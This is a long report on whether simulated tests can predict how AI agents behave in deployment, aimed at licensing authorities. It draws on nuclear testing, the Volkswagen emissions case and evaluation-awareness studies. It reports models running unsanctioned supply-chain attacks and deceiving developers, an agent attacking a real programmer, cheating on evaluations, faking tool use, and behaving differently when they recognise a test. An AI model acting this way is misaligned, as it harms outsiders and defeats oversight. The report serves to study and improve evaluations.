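The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in September 1992. Since then, the weapons laboratories have assessed the stockpile using computer models, records of earlier tests and new experiments. Some of these experiments compress plutonium with conventional explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories also take weapons from the stockpile every year to check for ageing.

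The laboratories express part of their confidence as a ratio, M/U. M is the margin between a weapon's expected performance and the point at which it would fail, and U is the uncertainty in both. A ratio well above 1 is reassuring. If new measurements increase the uncertainty or ageing reduces the margin, the ratio falls, and the laboratories can investigate or replace the affected part.

Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear components, review each other's work, and outside scientists with security clearances examine particular questions. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for most of the other components. Every year the three directors report to the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, on the condition of the weapons and whether an explosive test is necessary. This shows that independent review is possible in secret, though it depends on having two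 laboratories that could each have designed the weapon.

Nuclear weapons simulation is a poor precedent for approving a new product. The laboratories mostly predict the effects of small changes to designs they have already exploded, and they become less confident as a design departs from those. A licensing authority would often have to judge an AI model that differs more from any tested predecessor. The laboratories also stopped testing because of a political decision, not because anyone had shown that simulation could replace explosions.

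### Which conditions an AI agent meets

Five conditions recur in these precedents: known scientific laws, reference data, a narrow use, a subject that does not react to being tested, and feedback from real-world use. No case fully meets all five. AI is easier to test than the nuclear stockpile in one respect, because testers can run the actual product and need to simulate only its surroundings.

**Known laws.** The software around an agent meets this condition better than most physical systems do. A mock company can run the same accounting program as a real one, and a simulated bank can follow the real bank's written rules exactly. Simulating even well-understood physics requires more approximation. In a hypothetical example from Singh and colleagues, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact with a real object because the simulator idealised its gripper. However,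 no equations predict how the people around an agent will behave, such as what suppliers will write or how fraudsters will adapt. A general-purpose agent meets many more kinds of people and situations than the invoice agent does, so it is further from meeting this condition.

**Reference data.** No set of real-world records covers everything a general-purpose agent may do, but companies do have years of invoices, payments and disputes. A certifier could build a mock company from some firms' records, then check whether it reproduced the rates of duplicates, late complaints and changes to bank details at other firms. Fraud records are scarcer, because firms miss some fraud and may not want to disclose what they find. All these records also describe how people treated human clerks, and people may behave differently once they know that software reads their letters. The invoice agent therefore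 partly meets the condition, about as well as the first diabetes simulator, whose makers had to start with data on healthy people.

A general-purpose agent fails the narrow-use condition almost by definition, because its users decide what to do with it. An authority could still certify it for particular uses, but a certificate for paying invoices would be little evidence of the quality of its legal advice. The invoice agent can meet the condition if its certificate is as specific as the FDA's acceptance of a single meal. The certificate might cover invoices below €10,000 from existing suppliers, but exclude changes to bank details. The developer would also have to enforce these limits in the software, because customers will be tempted to use the agent for more.

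**The subject does not react to being tested.** An insulin algorithm meets this condition, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions only there. Pilots also know when they are in a simulator. This matters less for testing whether a pilot can land with one engine than for testing whether the pilot follows the rules on routine flights. An advanced AI model may also be able to recognise a test, and an invoice agent built on such a model would inherit that ability. A small program that only reads amounts and dates from invoices would come much closer to meeting the condition.

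**Feedback from the field.** In principle, software makes this condition easy to meet, because an agent can record everything it does. But somebody also has to discover which actions were wrong. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster will eventually complain, so people tend to find out about the invoice agent's worst errors. A general-purpose agent, however, may give a user bad advice that nobody traces back to it. The speed of change is another difficulty. Five years passed between the first diabetes simulator and its major revision, and developers might replace an AI model several times in that period.

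The mock company need not change as quickly as the AI models tested in it, because validation concerns the simulated surroundings, and suppliers and banks change more slowly. An authority could therefore reuse much of its evidence about the simulated suppliers for successive agents, although it would still need new forgeries and have to check whether people had begun to treat the agents differently. This favours narrow products, because one well-validated mock company could serve every developer that wanted to sell an invoice agent. For a general-purpose agent, the authority would need a validated environment for each use it was prepared to certify.

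## Whether results in a test environment hold outside it

A test in a mock company can give misleading results about an invoice agent even if the company matches real ones in every rate its builders checked. The test may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name says. For example, a test that an agent could pass by refusing every change of bank details shouldn't be called a test of "fraud resistance". A test that measures the right thing may still be run under conditions too different from real use. It then lacks predictive validity, meaning that its results don't forecast results in real use.

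A test can predict well for a while without measuring the right thing. Suppose careful developers also happen to train their agents to write tidy e-mails. A tidiness score would then predict which agents lose money, until developers learned that the authority was scoring tidiness and trained for that alone. A licensing authority cannot accept this weakness, though a researcher who only wants a forecast might, because every applicant for a license has a reason to study the test.

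### The same agents in test and in use

To measure predictive validity, an agency needs results for the same systems in both places. Suppose it tests five invoice agents in the mock company and then follows them for a year at their customers, with these invented results:

| Agent | Forged requests paid in the test, per 1,000 | Forged requests paid in use, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
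| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 25 |
| E | 15 | 40 |

Rank agreement is the easiest to check. Five agents make ten pairs, and the test puts every pair in the right order except B and C. Kendall's τ, a common measure, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, which here is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A company choosing between these agents could rely on the test.

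Calibration, the match between rates in the test and rates in use, is poor. Each agent paid between 2 and 4.5 times as many forgeries in use as in the test. If the law allowed 10 per 1,000 and the authority applied that limit directly to the test results, it would license D, which paid 25 in use. Dividing the limit by three, roughly the average error, would exclude D, but it would also exclude C, which paid only 8 in use. The authority should report wrongly licensed and wrongly refused agents separately, since a single accuracy figure would combine the two kinds of mistake.

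It would have trouble filling in such a table, because it learns nothing about the agents it refuses. If it licensed only A and B, it would never discover that C was good enough. Banks have the same problem with the loans they turn down. One way around this problem is to let some refused agents work at volunteer companies with a low payment limit.

### Novices in a laboratory

A biology trial shows how far good test scores can be from results in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the researchers chose models for the trial by their scores on such benchmarks.

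The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

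Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

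Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher success rates, at 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The researchers had planned the trial around even higher rates, so it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Expert judgement was a poor substitute for a paired comparison here, even for estimating how hard the work would be without AI.

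Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why the benchmark results looked so much better than the laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The benchmarks may well have measured the models' knowledge correctly, but it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of what a beginner could do with that knowledge. Measuring that requires testing beginners as they use the models.

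The trial is also a poor guide to today's risk because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against reading it as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

### Code, shops and robots

Programming allows a closer comparison, because automated tests and human reviewers can judge the same piece of code. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks from large open-source projects, ran the projects' automated tests on its work and then reviewed the code by hand. Many of the changes passed the tests, but none that METR reviewed was ready for the project to accept. Typical faults were too few new tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. The automated tests measured whether the code worked, which is only part of what a project's maintainers consider when deciding whether to accept it.

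*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites research which found that maintainers accepted most contributions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Tsay and colleagues, whom the study also cites, examined 659,501 proposed changes in 2014 and found that an author's earlier dealings with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Later research on 1,210 accepted repairs found that acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. An agency that checks its test against field results therefore has to establish what those results measure. For example, complaints from customers of the invoice agent partly reflect how closely customers read their bank statements.

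In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for several simulated months. It orders stock and sets prices, and a formula determines what customers buy. The best models could make a profit, although some runs collapsed after the agent misunderstood a delivery. Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Vending-Bench could not have predicted this, because its customers could only buy or not buy. One shop proves little about the simulation in general, but it suggests that the mock company needs suppliers who plead, flatter and make unusual requests.

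Robot researchers have had more success, at least with short tasks. SIMPLER, a 2024 project, recreated in simulation the scenes in which real robot arms had already been tested, and ran the same control programs in both. Its builders adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one, and placed photographs of the real scene behind it. The simulated success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The researchers also measured how serious the simulation's ranking mistakes were. For each system, their measure takes the largest difference in real rates between that system and any other that the simulation ranked the wrong way round, then averages over all systems. In the table of invoice agents, only B and C are out of order and their real rates differ by 1 per 1,000, so the measure is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4 per 1,000. That is small compared with the differences between most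 of the agents. But the robot tasks had no opponent who could adapt, as fraudsters do when an agent starts refusing forged letters.

### Forecasts checked against real conversations

The closest study to what a licensing authority would need comes from a developer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed names and other identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply. A second model judged the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool, and judged real conversations the same way after release. The study covered about 1.3 million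 conversations.

When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. On the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 per cent of the time. The older test was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

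Predicted and actual frequencies also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflected this would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each frequency would stay the same as under the previous model did about as well. The simulation came closer than this simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was most useful where the frequency had changed, beating the simple forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. An authority would care most about those cases, because where frequencies stay the same it can use the previous model's figures without running a test.

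The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had made a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in real conversations it had already had, which removed any difference in users' requests. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

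Tools are the hardest part of those surroundings to copy. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model imitated the tools. Another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the first model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

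OpenAI employees ran the study on OpenAI's own models. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real figures, which makes the result more credible, although they had changed the method after the model's release. The same judging model also did the scoring for both the forecasts and the real figures. If it consistently misses some kind of deceit, the two will agree but both will be wrong, so high predictive validity in this study does not establish construct validity.

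An outside body would not have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. For the invoice agent, an authority could ask volunteer companies for last year's files, stop each case just before the clerk decided and let the new agent decide instead. This would show how the agent handles real suppliers' letters, including strange ones that no scenario writer would invent.

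### The simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows what a government tester can learn without such data. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) designed the test after that summer's accidents and describe it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The researchers wanted to know how often a model would attack outsiders this way when told only to break into a practice network.

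Nothing in the test was connected to a real system. Language models imitated every tool, using a version of Petri, and the researchers switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking. They told a model what sorts of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour, then had it write 100 scenarios. In these scenarios, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and most runs began with a summary of long, unsuccessful work. In one example, the agent read that it had spent more than 19 hours on the task without gaining any access. None of the summary's suggestions mentioned a supply-chain attack.

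Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive a project's developers or used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The rates might have been higher with more time, because many runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account.

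Small details of the set-up had large effects. In the ten scenarios that provoked Astra most often, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", reduced this to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. It received a standard automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. If a human supervisor had answered no, the result might have been quite different. The test is therefore more informative about agents that work unattended than about agents whose users reply.

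Astra also often reasoned about whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes used this to justify going ahead. It occasionally identified real flaws in the simulation, but also reported some that did not exist. Souly and colleagues consider the main weakness of the result to be that this reasoning may have affected Astra's behavior, but they point out that breaking the rules of the exercise was a failure to follow instructions either way.

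A rate of 29.2 per cent is not a forecast for ordinary use. The rate in use is an average over all the situations in which people put the model,

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the rate of misconduct in situation i and wᵢ is that situation's share of real use. UK AISI measured p for situations that it had designed to be difficult. Nobody has published their share of real use, which is probably very small.

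The share of each kind of case can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the opposite of the British result. Both results may be right, because overall rates depend on the mix of cases. For example, one invoice agent might break its rules in 0.02 per cent of ordinary cases and 30 per cent of desperate ones, where every permitted method has failed, while another does so in 0.1 per cent and 6 per cent. If one case in 1,000 is desperate, the first agent has the lower overall rate, at about 0.05 per cent against 0.11 per cent. If one in 100 is desperate, it has the higher rate, at 0.32 per cent against 0.16 per cent. An authority would prefer the first agent if it tested only ordinary cases and the second if it tested only desperate ones.

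### Whether earlier tests gave warning

Testers had seen milder forms of the conduct that later caused real incidents. In March 2026 UK AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sealed environment. On 21 July, four days before its own agents began acting against real people, it reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The Decoder reports that all five models it examined used shortcuts or prohibited actions, with rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face, did so in 12.6 per cent of runs. In June METR had also detected an unusual amount of cheating by that model.

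These tests correctly indicated that the models would break rules when a task was hard, but they gave little indication of how far a model would go or which model would go furthest. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five, yet Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted in its own incident. Both the models and the tasks differed, which is why it is hard to forecast from an earlier test.

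Testers also failed to act on what they knew. UK AISI knew that models broke rules inside its sealed tests, but it gave them unmonitored live internet access without working out what that behaviour could lead to in the new setting. Before each change in test conditions, an agency could require its staff to write down what a model could reach under the new conditions if it cheated at the rate already measured.

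The simulated supply-chain attacks came after the incidents and drew on them. They show that testers can safely reproduce a known kind of failure and look for it in the next model, but not that testers would have found it beforehand. UK AISI describes spotting new failures as "an urgent and open technical question".

Williams and colleagues offer modest evidence that such discovery is possible. They ran an automatic search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking in advance. But they ran the search afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. The attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages, so testing one agent at a time could not have revealed it.

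### Errors in both directions

A test usually overstates what a system can do if the task is tidier than real work. Zero Energy, the hardest of UK AISI's published cyber ranges, has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment most companies keep. The models also had a single clear goal, to obtain one administrator's password code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

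The centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test would understate the danger to those networks. Leaving out people can make a test overstate or understate the danger, because real employees might notice the intruder but might also open its e-mail and give it a password. Old equipment can likewise confuse an attacker or let one in. Besides listing what a simulation omits, somebody has to work out how each omission affects the result, and often the only way to find out is to add the missing part and run the test again.

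Tests also understate ability when the tester gives up sooner than a user would. According to its summary of the work, UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Help Net Security reports that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results on Zero Energy. Users keep finding such improvements for years after a release, so a certificate based on a model's inability to do something becomes less reliable over time, even if nobody changes the model.

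### Which results transfer best

The invoice agent's test results would be most likely to hold elsewhere for work that depends only on documents and software. If the agent matches invoices to purchase orders correctly in the real accounting program, using real files, it will very likely do so for a customer that uses the same program. Similarly, an agent that breaks into an exact copy of a payment system can break into the original, unless the original has defences that the copy lacks.

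Test results are generally more reliable for comparing two agents than for estimating rates, provided that both agents face the same mixture of easy and difficult cases as they would in use. The authority could say with some confidence that a new version pays far more forged invoices than the old one, but still be unsure whether customers will see 3 or 9 in every 1,000. Small differences are less reliable, because in OpenAI's data the frequency of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's period of use than between that model and the next.

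How the agent deals with people is harder to forecast, as the shop in San Francisco showed. Replaying last year's correspondence solves only part of the problem, because the people who wrote it cannot react to the new agent. A supplier cannot answer the agent's question, and a fraudster cannot notice that the agent never telephones and write a different letter. To test how the agent handles such reactions, the authority would need a supervised trial with real correspondents, or paid attackers who keep trying to get past the mock company after the first refusal.

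## Systems that can tell they are being tested

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven around California with instruments on board. All three had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, where a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the researchers worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and that their findings led federal and Californian regulators to the cause of the excess emissions.

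Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only while the test lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The laboratory measurements were correct, but the EPA had certified Volkswagen's cars on the assumption that a car behaves on the road much as it does in the laboratory. The affected cars covered seven model years. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 models without an explanation.

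The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on the motorway. On the road, a car could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later up to 1.43 times. The EU kept the laboratory test, whose fixed conditions make it easier to compare cars.

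An authority that licensed the invoice agent after a test in a mock company would make the same assumption as the EPA did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the EPA's test, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, a difficulty the EPA did not face. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed two open models through training and found that both already distinguished tests from ordinary use before their developers taught them to follow instructions.

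### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it. The invoice agent might recognise that a batch of supplier letters is invented and, whether or not it says so in its written reasoning, still handle a forged request as usual. The test result is misleading only if the agent behaves differently because it recognised the test, for example by checking the request more carefully than it would in a customer's office. This change in behaviour is the hardest of the three to measure.

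To measure recognition, testers can ask a model to sort records of past conversations into tests and real use. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that when given one record from a test and one from real use, it rated the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did better on records of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for testbeds that simulate a company, because the models in them would be working as agents with tools.

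Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts for ChatGPT are described above, compared ordinary tests with real use of GPT-5.2. They had a fresh copy of the model label each record and used a monitor to check the reasoning for mentions of tests or grading. An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

| Sign of awareness | Ordinary tests | Real use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
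| A fresh copy of the model labels the record a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee the work | 0.84 to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The labels seem to have depended mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

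Testers with access to a model's internal states can look for recognition there. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested real use or a test. For each pair they subtracted the internal state a for the test version from the state for the real-use version, and averaged the differences:

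v = (1/16) × Σ (a_use − a_test).

They then scored new prompts by how far the model's internal states pointed along v. In all six open models they examined, the score at the best layer separated real chats from benchmark questions, with a result above 0.7 on the scale Needham used. Differences in topic and style between chats and benchmarks may explain part of this separation, though the matched pairs make that less likely.

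Searching a model's reasoning is the simplest way to find remarks that it is being tested. Such remarks have become more common. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports them in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent within a single experimental training run.

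A model's silence about being tested is weaker evidence that it has not noticed. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which answers contained one. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a randomly chosen direction did about as well in most of the models. *Measuring Non-Verbalised Eval Awareness* is more reassuring. It examines models that researchers had trained to add optional labels to program code whenever they took a task for a test, so that the labels revealed any unspoken awareness. These models nearly always said what they had noticed, unless they were instructed to answer at once without reasoning. But they were specially trained, and larger commercial models may differ from those in both studies.

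### How awareness distorts a measured rate

Suppose a system suspects a test in a share q of cases. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it suspects a test and m₀ when it does not, so its overall rate is q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀. If m₁ and m₀ are the same in the test and in use, the measured rate differs from the real one by

(q_test − q_use) × (m₁ − m₀).

Suppose the invoice agent suspects a test in 80 per cent of cases in the mock company and 10 per cent at real customers. It pays 0.5 per cent of forged requests when suspicious and 4 per cent when not. The authority would measure a payment rate of 1.2 per cent, but the rate at customers would be 3.65 per cent. The error disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both places, or if suspicion makes no difference to what it pays. Testers can try to reduce suspicion by making the test more realistic, and developers can try to train the agent to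 behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Counting how often a system mentions tests gives the authority only one of the numbers it needs.

### Experiments on conduct

Researchers can estimate how much a system's conduct depends on whether it thinks it is being tested by changing that belief and keeping the task the same. The crudest method is to tell the system that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which a programming task offered a tempting shortcut, and one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. It made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2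 had also cheated on only about 10 per cent of a set of such traps, a third of the next best model's rate, and it did cheat on an ordinary task with faulty scoring. An authority that had used only the traps might have thought the model much more honest than it is.

Telling a model that it may be watched can have a similar effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an Indian study of ten models, most of them fairly old. The researchers gave the models everyday dilemmas in which a rule conflicted with a value such as sympathy. When told that their answers might be monitored, the models followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

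Anthropic instead finds the internal pattern that goes with tests, suppresses it while the model works and checks whether the model behaves worse. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had little effect elsewhere, according to the company's words quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the same experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, reports much the same result, and adds that the model with the pattern suppressed still misbehaved less than two older models did with nothing suppressed. These results are hard to interpret because a model may use the same pattern to recognise people who are trying to misuse it. Suppressing the pattern might then make the model gullible, and its worse behaviour would be little evidence of how it treats real customers.

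Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model, o3, not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They also found evidence that the model's awareness of being tested reduced such actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, cite a finding by UK AISI and the AI research company Goodfire that such awareness makes newer open models look safer than they are.

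Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. They compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

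The model's behaviour depended on what it thought the test was about. When its reasoning correctly identified the purpose, it respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, it did so only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests and real cases only approximately, but *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found something similar in a smaller open model. That model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits.

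An authority therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every result. The difference in conduct in the formula above may be positive for one test and negative for another, even for the same system.

### Fake surroundings and real people

UK AISI encountered both kinds of distortion when it investigated the accident in which an agent running on Mythos 5 attacked a volunteer programmer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models in the simulated supply-chain scenarios described earlier. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

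This may be a great improvement. But the later Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently credit the better conduct to better alignment. Mythos 5's reasoning also somewhat understates its awareness of being tested, since it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of cases when they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

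A model may also notice that its surroundings are artificial without concluding that anyone is judging its conduct. It may then behave worse than it would in real use, because nothing it does can hurt anyone. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the replies from its tools were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their closer experiments because of its high rate.

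They still recommend counting such misconduct as important evidence, because models sometimes make the same claim when it is false. In the July accident, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated. The researchers later replayed the episode with imitation tools and added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its own work, indicating that the programmer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The model's answers about its situation were a poor guide to its behavior. It usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when allowed to carry on working. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

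An AI system could mistake real use for a test. Volkswagen's cars, which were programmed to detect emissions tests, are not known to have made this error on the road. But an invoice agent that decided a real supplier was part of an exercise could do a lot of damage, so the authority should test for this separately.

### Making a test harder to recognise

Tests built from real usage records remove many of the signs that give a test away. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three signs of awareness in the table above occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The remaining problems are mostly with tools. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that inconsistent replies from imitation tools can reveal even a test made from real conversations, and that a test environment one generation of models accepts may look artificial to the next. A realism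 check would therefore become outdated as new models appeared, even if the test stayed the same.

Models can recognise some tests however good the imitation is. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a close copy of a commercial programming assistant and ran it on ordinary tasks that UK AISI staff had given the real one. When models were shown a real record and a test record and asked which was the test, they did little better than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the same copy for scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research, models could pick out the test, often because the task was so sensitive. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario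 was.

Accounts departments routinely receive forged requests, so a forged request doesn't reveal to the invoice agent that it is being tested. If the agent is suspicious of such requests, this doesn't undermine the test as long as it is equally suspicious at real companies and in the mock one. A test of whether an agent would help conceal a large fraud by its own employer is much harder to disguise.

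### Scoring realism

Williams and colleagues scored the realism of their imitation tools by having a judge model pick the real session out of each pair. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the simulated session as the real one, and is ideally about 50 per cent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies this measure to 50 real programming sessions. The researchers re-created each session from the user's first message, then had the judge compare each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever session came first.

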